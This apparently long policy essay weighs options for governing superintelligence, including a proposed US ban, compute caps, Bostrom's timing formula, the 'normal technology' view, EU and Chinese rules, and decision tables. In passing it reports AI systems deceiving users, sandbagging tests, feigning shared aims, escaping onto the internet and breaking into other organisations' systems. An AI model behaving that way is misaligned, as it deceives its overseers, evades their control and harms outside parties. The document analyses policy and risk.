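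Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the Statement has conditions for lifting its prohibition. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and companies would then need approval before releasing advanced systems. Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* that violators could get up to 20 years in prison, while companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

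Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it was unlikely to pass Congress. The bill had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January, its sponsors will have to start again. They also face opposition from President Trump, who said that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", though he was using the word for AI in general.

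The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect whether or not it gets them. The usual objection is that China would catch up, and the MIRI team itself estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company did. Even a pause by both countries might last only a couple of years before someone elsewhere caught up, unless they enforced it on everyone else.

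### Deciding what to forbid

Drafting the ban is harder than it sounds. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence in two ways. One covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. (Because the bill has its own definition, it would not ban everything that federal agencies now call Super Intelligence.)

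The word "match" sets a much lower bar than "superintelligence" usually does, one closer to AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the ban might apply to a product already on sale.

The bill also bans AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. This looks right, at least for deception, since developers have often caught their models lying to users. According to Roll Call, Casar said when the sponsors presented the bill that it would not pause all AI systems, but companies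 that risk the corporate death penalty would want to know which systems it covers.

Under the MIRI team's narrower definition, an AI is superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This is unfair to a company that wanted to train a large, harmless model, but the company would know in advance what is legal. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and someone would have to rule on each one.

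### When training gets cheaper

A fixed limit on training computation gets weaker every year as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft agreement cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today (Aguirre's limit) would take 10^24 (MIRI's limit) in a little over six years.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. If training becomes three times as efficient each year for five years, a single H100 chip, which cost about $30,000 in 2025, would need about seven weeks to train a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computing at once. Aguirre admits that the caps would become harder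 to maintain and might stop being useful, but thinks they would gain valuable time.

The MIRI team proposes banning the research as well. The ban would cover developing, publishing or teaching methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and designing more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. If the ban cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to 1.3-fold, training costs would take about 26 years to fall a thousandfold, instead of six. A research ban could contribute more to a long delay than any particular limit on chips.

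Restricting research would also be the hardest part to enforce, and the most troubling for anyone who cares about free inquiry. The US set a precedent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. Whether that is constitutional remains unresolved. The MIRI team thinks monitoring is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a small group looking for an alternative to deep learning might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

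AI progress since the draft appeared has made this worse. The draft's monitoring plan relies on a judgement from August 2025 that the models available then could do little to advance AI research. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. The MIRI team had warned that once models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. Inspectors would then have to monitor what the chips are doing in far more detail, and tracking a few thousand researchers would no longer be enough.

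### Power for the enforcers

An institution that can switch off the world's AI chips has a great deal of power. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a strong control apparatus could push the future in a totalitarian direction, and that a temporary ban could become permanent. The draft agreement gives some grounds for the second worry because the council can amend it only by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore refuse to relax the limits long after the danger had passed.

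The MIRI team replies that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its developers might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Aguirre adds that regulators could monitor chips without seeing anyone's data, and could require several independent parties to approve a licence before the chips run.

These replies are fair if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. If it was never going to arrive, the world would have accepted the surveillance for nothing. The risk of abuse also depends on what the inspectors monitor. Counting large clusters of chips affects a few companies, while checking what researchers publish and teach affects universities too.

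### What delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and even ageing, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if ageing stopped. On those assumptions, building superintelligence raises their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

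The result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, whereas both the Statement and MIRI's draft would allow it eventually.

Bostrom therefore also calculates the best time to wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

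Here p is the risk of catastrophe if people launch superintelligence now, and r measures how fast safety research reduces that risk. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before a successful launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. It produces these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
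|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk from superintelligence is 10 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by one percentage point, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime, so waiting leaves people worse off on balance. The MIRI team calls the same 10 per cent risk unacceptable.

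Much of this disagreement is about facts. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the expected outcome and that safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 95 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is 21 years, close to the decades MIRI has in mind. But the formula then favours launching superintelligence despite a 32 per cent chance that it kills everyone, because people alive today would by that point lose more years of life from further delay than they would gain.

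Few advocates of a ban would accept that, since they also care about people not yet born. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 10,000 years to its future on average, so a year's delay hardly matters. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation, though he says in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue this is the correct stance. The mathematician Olle Häggström still considers the paper a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances (*Full speed ahead*).

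Aguirre replies instead that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023, so it would be legal under either cap. Aguirre admits that curing every disease would take longer this way, but argues that almost everyone would still get the rewards if people waited until superintelligence was safe. That is roughly true if the delay is a few years. Over twenty years, more than 1.2 billion people would die at today's rate, though earlier superintelligence would have saved only some of them.

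Bostrom and the MIRI team also disagree about when to stop. Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, because researchers learn most about safety from the actual system. He fears that an early pause would use up the public's patience, or let chips and algorithms improve so much that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. The MIRI team would stop before anyone trains such a system, since nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce something dangerous, and once one does, it may be too late to contain it. OpenAI paused in September because a research model had already got onto the internet, which is some evidence for stopping earlier. But a late pause is much easier to arrange, because only a few developers need to agree to it, and only for a short time.

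## What do governments do if they assume superintelligence is doubtful or distant?

Governments that assume superintelligence is doubtful or distant concentrate on the AI that people already use. They decide who may link personal records, which decisions software may make about people, and how to help workers who lose their jobs. They also assess how well hospitals and power grids would withstand an attack. Much of this would be worth doing even if superintelligence were close. The danger is that these governments may also stop looking for evidence that their assumption is wrong.

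### The case for treating AI as normal

O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an early version of this case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He saw AI as the latest step in the decades-long spread of data and mathematics into daily life, so most of its problems looked familiar to him. Software that forecasts crime hotspots, for example, repeats the flaws of earlier predictive policing.

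Some of his technical evidence has aged badly. He credited AI's scientific discoveries to the scientists who had recast old problems to suit the machine, which poorly describes this year's mathematics. But his advice doesn't depend on that evidence. When software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, they have the same complaint whether or not AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated the position most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their main claim is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because somebody has to turn each new method into products, and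 organisations then have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, when owners had rebuilt their factories around production lines. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn from millions of crashes.

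Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, because people can use AI themselves. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, and argue that AI tools give people more of it. Narayanan defended this view in October on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). He and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction already looks doubtful, since Alexander reports that AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The persuasion prediction is hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to experiments in which AI persuades people to donate to charity, because people often do that willingly.

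A better feature of their argument is that it allows for AI's capabilities to keep growing, which they accept will probably happen. They say the economic effects would still be slow even if research sped up enormously. This is plausible for benefits such as better hospitals, which depend on many people changing their habits. It is much less convincing for harm because, as they concede in a later essay, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

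A misbehaving AI system may also cause harm before it is widely adopted. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with an important one. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the attack did limited damage and that OpenAI then tightened its controls, which is how they expect organisations to learn. That process depends on accidents being small enough to learn from.

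### What its defenders have said in 2026

The position has shifted a little. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts improving itself. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

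By November, AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and several companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation and wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think people and institutions will set the pace of social change, and they criticise both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics for ignoring such bottlenecks. They equally criticise people who point out a bottleneck without asking whether it can be eased. If clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, for instance, they want to know whether regulators could make trials faster.

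They now doubt self-improvement mainly because AI systems do worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers. Kapoor's team gave an AI system the research questions from two real papers and had it write its own paper on each, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit per paper. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but the original authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6, partly because it settled on hypotheses too early, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) ("Forget it, AI can't do your research yet"). Owen and Bye (2026) found something similar at Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* When the best models were asked to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published, they achieved at most 15 per cent of its gains.

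These results are useful but will soon be out of date, because Kapoor's team used Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic has since released a much stronger model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came ten days after the November statement. It fits the claimed gap, because a computer could check it, but it doesn't show that the gap will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models to get early warning, so evidence could overturn their view.

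### Privacy, fraud and rules for each industry

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks come from people and companies using it for their own ends. Their list includes discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. They think these risks deserve far more attention than an AI takeover.

*Deep learning, deep knowledge, and super-intelligence* gave two examples in 2015 of how linked records would affect privacy. Police could find past crimes that nobody had reported, and an employer could learn about embarrassing things someone did years ago. These call for different laws. A legislature can restrict police searches by requiring a warrant or keeping tax files separate. That does little about an employer who pieces together public posts for a few dollars, so the law also has to restrict how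 employers use what they learn.

Laws against discrimination also need to define carefully what they cover. Narayanan and Kapoor object to labelling a whole field such as hiring or insurance "high-risk", because the tasks within it differ so much. Software that reads a scanned benefits form can do far less harm than software that decides the claim.

Governments that assume superintelligence is doubtful or distant would rather not rely on AI companies to prevent misuse such as fraud. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal passwords. These governments therefore put more faith in email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

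For accidents they prefer rules for each industry, and self-driving cars are their best example. Waymo, which they consider the most cautious of four American developers, leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and closed, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies is a small sample, but it makes sense that the more cautious companies did better, because a crash is easy to blame on the car. Social media companies had less reason to be careful, because it is hard to prove that a feed harmed anyone. Linking records looks more like social media, since someone who doesn't get a job rarely learns that a wrongly matched file was the reason. Market pressure probably won't solve that problem unless people have a right to see and correct their files.

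Doubting superintelligence changes competition policy the most. When thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw affects them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour many developers and open releases. They admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, and nobody can recall an open-weight model if they are wrong.

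Kapoor and Narayanan's general remedy is resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep working. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they defend it against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's dangers justify restricting what companies may release. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They call an intervention "extraordinary" if it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification they think it needs.

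Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restricting models gives defenders only a few more months. The House committee's evidence supports this, since Zhipu's open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview's attack tools five months later. But a small hospital with old computers may need much longer than five months to secure them, which makes those months more valuable. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and think early government access to new models could help defenders if officials handle it well.

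They also give a believable reason why governments neglect resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Their case is not against ordinary regulation and, as the law review site Jotwell points out, does not extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### The jobs forecast of 2015

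The 2015 essay said politicians should worry first about AI that "will quickly destroy a large percentage of today's jobs". Almost twelve years later, that has not happened. American employers had about 141 million people on their payrolls in early 2015 and more than 155 million a decade later. Unemployment was about 5.5 per cent when the essay appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan report Thompson's finding that it was below 5 per cent in 2026, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

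National totals can hide harm to particular groups of workers, however. *AI as Normal Technology* mentions substantial losses among copywriters and translators. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Companies may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced staff, in which case the damage would take years to appear in the unemployment rate.

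So the essay was wrong about "quickly", but it is too early to judge the rest. Employment figures show what companies did with last year's AI, which is little guide to what they will do with AI that can handle a whole job. A government that isn't sure can still prepare with unemployment insurance, which pays out automatically if jobs disappear and costs little extra if they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor also want stronger safety nets and more training, and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts.

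### China's "AI Plus" and the EU's AI Act

China's "AI Plus" plan is probably the largest programme built around using existing AI. Its adoption targets fit the normal technology view that a country gains more from spreading a technology than from inventing it. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. A phone whose owner never opens its AI assistant might count towards the targets without making anyone more productive.

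AI Plus also shows that a government can base its policy on existing AI without giving priority to privacy. Adopting AI under the plan will make it easier for officials to link records. Whether that leads to better services or closer surveillance depends on other laws and on who can enforce them against the state.

The plan makes some provision for more capable systems by supporting research on better models and calling for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. A separate Chinese framework for AI safety, updated in September 2025, lists loss of human control among the risks. These provisions are much vaguer than the adoption targets, but officials could build on them.

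The European Union's AI Act also focuses on particular uses of AI, but mostly restricts them. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including social scoring and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It puts stricter duties on "high-risk" uses in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and migration. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, largely because the technical standards were not ready.

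Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules like the Act's list of high-risk areas. The Act partly meets their objection by exempting software that does only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents. It doesn't exempt software that profiles people, which is sensible if linked records are the main worry.

The Act has separate rules for more capable, general-purpose models, and these have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. An accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks to assess. The threshold is ten times MIRI's proposed limit and a hundredth of Aguirre's, but it triggers duties rather than a ban. If training keeps getting three times as efficient every year, a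 model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fall below the threshold in a little over two years. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, but it must first recognize the need to do so.

The proposed delay to Europe's law would postpone the rules on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, which are already in use, but not the rules on the most powerful models. This is a little odd, because the law was meant to start from present uses. Its bans on certain practices did come first, but the rules for the most powerful models took effect a year before the high-risk rules were due to start.

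### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

O'Shaughnessy worried that talk of superintelligence would draw attention away from present harms. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this worry in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

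The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, at least just after reading a headline. But a survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature has a limited number of hearings and staff, so attention to catastrophe could still displace work on immediate harms there.

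O'Shaughnessy's examples are of that second kind of competition. The commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they committed the companies to little on products already on sale. At the Senate hearing, Altman proposed licences for future models, and O'Shaughnessy thought he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

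These examples show that companies can use future risks to change the subject, but they don't show that Congress would otherwise have passed a privacy law. American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, so the debate about superintelligence hardly stopped state lawmakers from working on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan see little concrete action in Washington, even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and protection for safety researchers, but gridlock explains this inaction at least as well as distraction does.

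Crowding out is harder to judge in research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on what models could do, while surprisingly little is known about how criminals actually use them. If a government agency with a fixed budget pays for one kind of research, it has less for the other. But a donor who gives to prevent extinction might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. Measuring crowding out would require tracking budgets and committee time, which the survey experiments did not attempt.

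Crowding out can also affect who takes part in decisions. O'Shaughnessy expected that treating AI as a security threat would move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. The June 2026 order partly supports this prediction, since the NSA uses secret benchmarks to decide which models the government reviews. Secrecy may be justified for tests of hacking ability, but officials could still discuss hiring software and benefits decisions in public.

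### Could waiting for proof leave too little time?

People who expect superintelligence soon object that doubters keep moving the point at which they would start to worry. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have counted AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving famous mathematical problems as warning signs. Both have now happened. He has lost patience with people who then name a further feat and promise to reconsider when AI achieves it.

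The warning may also be very short. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that, one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Laws can take years to come into force. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and even on the original timetable its main high-risk rules would have started more than five years later. Cotra's naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. Even if it took three times as long, a law begun now at the EU's pace would come into force too late.

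Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The true chance was always either zero or one, and more measurements showed that the asteroid would miss. They want research to settle the question about AI in the same way before governments do anything drastic. But astronomers knew how long they could safely keep measuring because they had a date for the possible impact, and nobody has a date for an AI catastrophe.

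*AI Is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be right, but it is no better an argument than dismissing superintelligence because executives profit from the idea.

A more useful reply to the objection is that governments can build resilience without waiting for proof. A hospital that can keep treating patients without its computers is better protected against criminals, a foreign army and an AI system that has escaped its developer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that defences against misuse would also help against AI that acts on its own, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of RAND likewise puts resilience at the core of national AI strategy and includes superintelligence among the systems a strategy has to consider.

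How much resilience helps depends on what the advanced system can do. Backups and secure networks should work reasonably well against AI somewhat better than today's, particularly if defenders have similar tools. A superintelligence might look for weaknesses nobody had thought to protect, and could attack many systems at once, including those needed for recovery. Resilience also takes years to build. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks, so a government that relies on it has little in place yet.

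## How should a government choose when it does not know which assumption is true?

A government that doesn't know whether anyone can stop superintelligence should begin with measures that help either way, such as making AI companies report accidents. It should also decide in advance what evidence would change its policy. These steps won't settle whether to race for superintelligence or restrain its development. That choice depends more on whether restraint would work than on how likely superintelligence is.

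### A table of invented losses

Suppose a government considers three possibilities. Superintelligence may be coming soon whatever anyone does (probability a), coming soon unless governments prevent it (probability b), or decades away (probability c). The government can race to build it, try to restrain everyone from building it, or take only near-term measures, which deal with the AI people already use. The losses below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 100.

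| Policy | Unstoppable (a) | Preventable (b) | Decades away (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Restrain | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Near-term measures only | 60 | 70 | 10 |

If superintelligence is unstoppable, restraint does worst, because a less careful rival builds it first. If it is preventable, racing and near-term measures do equally badly, because somebody builds a dangerous machine that governments could have prevented. If it is decades away, racing wastes money and restraint gives up useful research for no benefit.

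A policy's expected loss is the average of its losses, weighted by the probabilities. It is 30a + 70b + 30c for racing and 80a + 20b + 40c for restraint, so restraint has the lower expected loss when 50b exceeds 50a + 10c. The chance that superintelligence is decades away (c) has only a fifth of the weight of a or b in this comparison, so the choice depends mainly on whether superintelligence is preventable. Expert forecasts help little because they mostly estimate when AI will reach some level and don't separate a from b.

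If a, b and c are the probabilities that superintelligence is unstoppable, preventable and decades away, near-term measures have an expected loss of 60a + 70b + 10c. This is lower than the expected loss from racing when c exceeds 1.5a. The value of b does not affect the comparison because the two policies do equally badly if superintelligence is preventable. A government that sees a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence is unstoppable should therefore prefer near-term measures to racing if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence is decades away.

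These are the expected losses for three sets of beliefs:

| a, b, c | Race | Restrain | Near-term measures | Restrain, if failure costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 42 | 50 | 48 | 38 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 46 | 44 | 49 | 35 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 42 | 42 | 38 | 36 |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from "unstoppable" to "preventable" is enough to change the best of the original policies from racing to restraint. The last column lowers only the loss from attempting restraint when superintelligence is unstoppable, from 80 to 50. That might be realistic if the government kept its chips and researchers ready, so that it would lose only part of its lead if the attempt failed. Restraint then beats racing when 50b exceeds 20a + 10c, and has the lowest expected loss in every row. Governments have some control over this loss, and Lifland's proposal to pause, negotiate, and resume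 if China races regardless is partly a way to reduce it.

### Regret and the value of waiting

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without probabilities. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy would have done in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Unstoppable | Preventable | Decades away | Largest regret |
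|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Restrain | 50 | 0 | 30 | 50 |
| Near-term measures only | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

With these numbers the rule does not favour any policy, because each could turn out to be 50 points worse than the best one. If failed restraint loses 50 points rather than 80, restraint's largest regret falls to 30 and it becomes the best choice. But the rule ignores probabilities, which can lead to odd results. A government that was 95 per cent sure superintelligence was decades away, and split the rest evenly among the other assumptions, would still have to choose restraint, even though restraint's expected loss would be about 40, against 13 for near-term measures.

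Both methods assume that the government chooses once. If it could first find out which assumption is true, it would lose only 30, 20 or 10 points. With equal probabilities, its expected loss would be 20, compared with 43 for racing, the best policy without that knowledge. Being able to decide later therefore has an "option value" of up to 23 points here.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Suppose the government takes near-term measures while it waits to learn which assumption is true, and waiting adds 10 points to every loss. The expected loss is 30 if the answer comes in time, and about 57 if it comes too late and the government is left with the near-term measures. Waiting then has a lower expected loss than racing only if the answer has a better than even chance of coming in time.

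Option value is also a reason to prefer steps that a government can undo. A government can usually end a pause, but nobody can take back a superintelligence that has escaped control. This favours restraint somewhat, though less than it may appear, because restraint could also have permanent effects. A government that lost its lead might never regain it if a rival's superintelligence gave that rival lasting dominance, and Bostrom worries that control agencies might never give up their powers. A six-month limit with a fixed end date preserves more options than either a permanent ban or a national project to build superintelligence.

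### Can invented numbers disguise a preference?

Officials can easily adjust the scores to support the policy they already favour and present the result as analysis. One who favours racing can raise the harm score for failed restraint to 95, while one who favours restraint can lower it to 50. The scale also contains a moral judgement, since building a preventable superintelligence is scored as seven times as bad as taking near-term measures when superintelligence is decades away (70 against 10). Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would find that ratio absurdly low.

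The government's own policy also affects the probabilities, since superintelligence is more preventable if the United States and China are both willing to prevent it. In the table, the probabilities are fixed but unknown.

This objection is a good reason to ignore the totals, such as the 42 for racing, which doesn't measure any real quantity. But the thresholds are still useful. Two officials who disagree can use the algebra to find out whether they differ about China, the danger of superintelligence or the harm a failed pause would do. It would help if supporters of each policy filled in the table separately before anyone did the calculation. The calculation doesn't settle the matter here, because the answer changes within the range of numbers that sensible people accept.

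### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually have to act without full knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report deliberately recommends no policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries.

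The dilemma is worse for AI than for most technologies because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years. Companies also know things that governments don't, such as what went wrong in training and what their unreleased models can do. Independent researchers can't simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours waiting, though it may sound neutral. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that people used similar arguments to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They want the first AI regulations to produce evidence by making risks easier to identify and study. This is a sensible way to resolve at least part of the dilemma, because in the waiting example such rules raise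 the chance that the government gets its answer in time.

### Deciding in advance what would change the policy

A government can also agree now on what it will do later. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Development would be delayed if the safeguards weren't ready. In its main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model could do this would have to stop users from getting such advice and stop terrorists from stealing the model, or not keep the model.

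People who disagree about the future can still accept such a commitment, because those who think the capability is close expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off expect to pay for little more than some tests.

Several kinds of measurement could trigger action on superintelligence:

- AI agents complete, unaided, most of the research tasks that a leading company gives them. OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026.
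- Outside evaluators find that AI progress has sped up by more than an agreed factor, and is still speeding up.
- A model evades its developer's monitoring when nobody has set it up to do so.

These signals would mostly show that superintelligence isn't decades away. They would be much weaker evidence about whether it can be prevented, which matters more for the choice between racing and restraint. To judge that, a government needs other signals, such as whether China will register its large chip clusters, whether rivals keep to a short pause, and whether a small group can match a frontier model with few chips. Most published commitments are about capabilities, so they don't address whether superintelligence can be prevented.

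The signals might also come late. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict what a model will do in use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. A model may fail a test and then pass it with better instructions or more tools. The first model to cross a threshold will probably be one that a company uses internally and outsiders can't test.

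The usual remedy is a buffer, which means acting when a model gets near the dangerous capability. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs a year to prepare safeguards. It then has to set the trigger 15 months ahead of the danger. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, that is 17.5 points of progress, so a much weaker model than the dangerous one would have to set off the preparations. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

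Critics doubt that people will act when an agreed trigger is reached. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already done, or nearly done, things that in 2020 would have seemed good reasons to pause, such as pretending to share its developers' aims. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* discusses a treaty based on such triggers and raises the worry that countries would "race to the brink" and then have to hope they could stop.

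The first criticism relies on hindsight, since those imaginary commitments bound nobody, and some of the behaviour appeared in experiments that did no harm. It is still a good argument for writing triggers precisely and naming who decides whether a model has met them. OpenAI's August 2026 pause over Astra's possible hacking ability shows that a capability finding can stop some training. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the model and chose when to resume. A government that relies on triggers needs its own evaluators and the legal power to act on what they find.

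### Measures that help in all three cases

People with opposite forecasts of AI progress can support several of the same policies. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague, who had together written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. All of them supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though they disagreed about whether one was likely.

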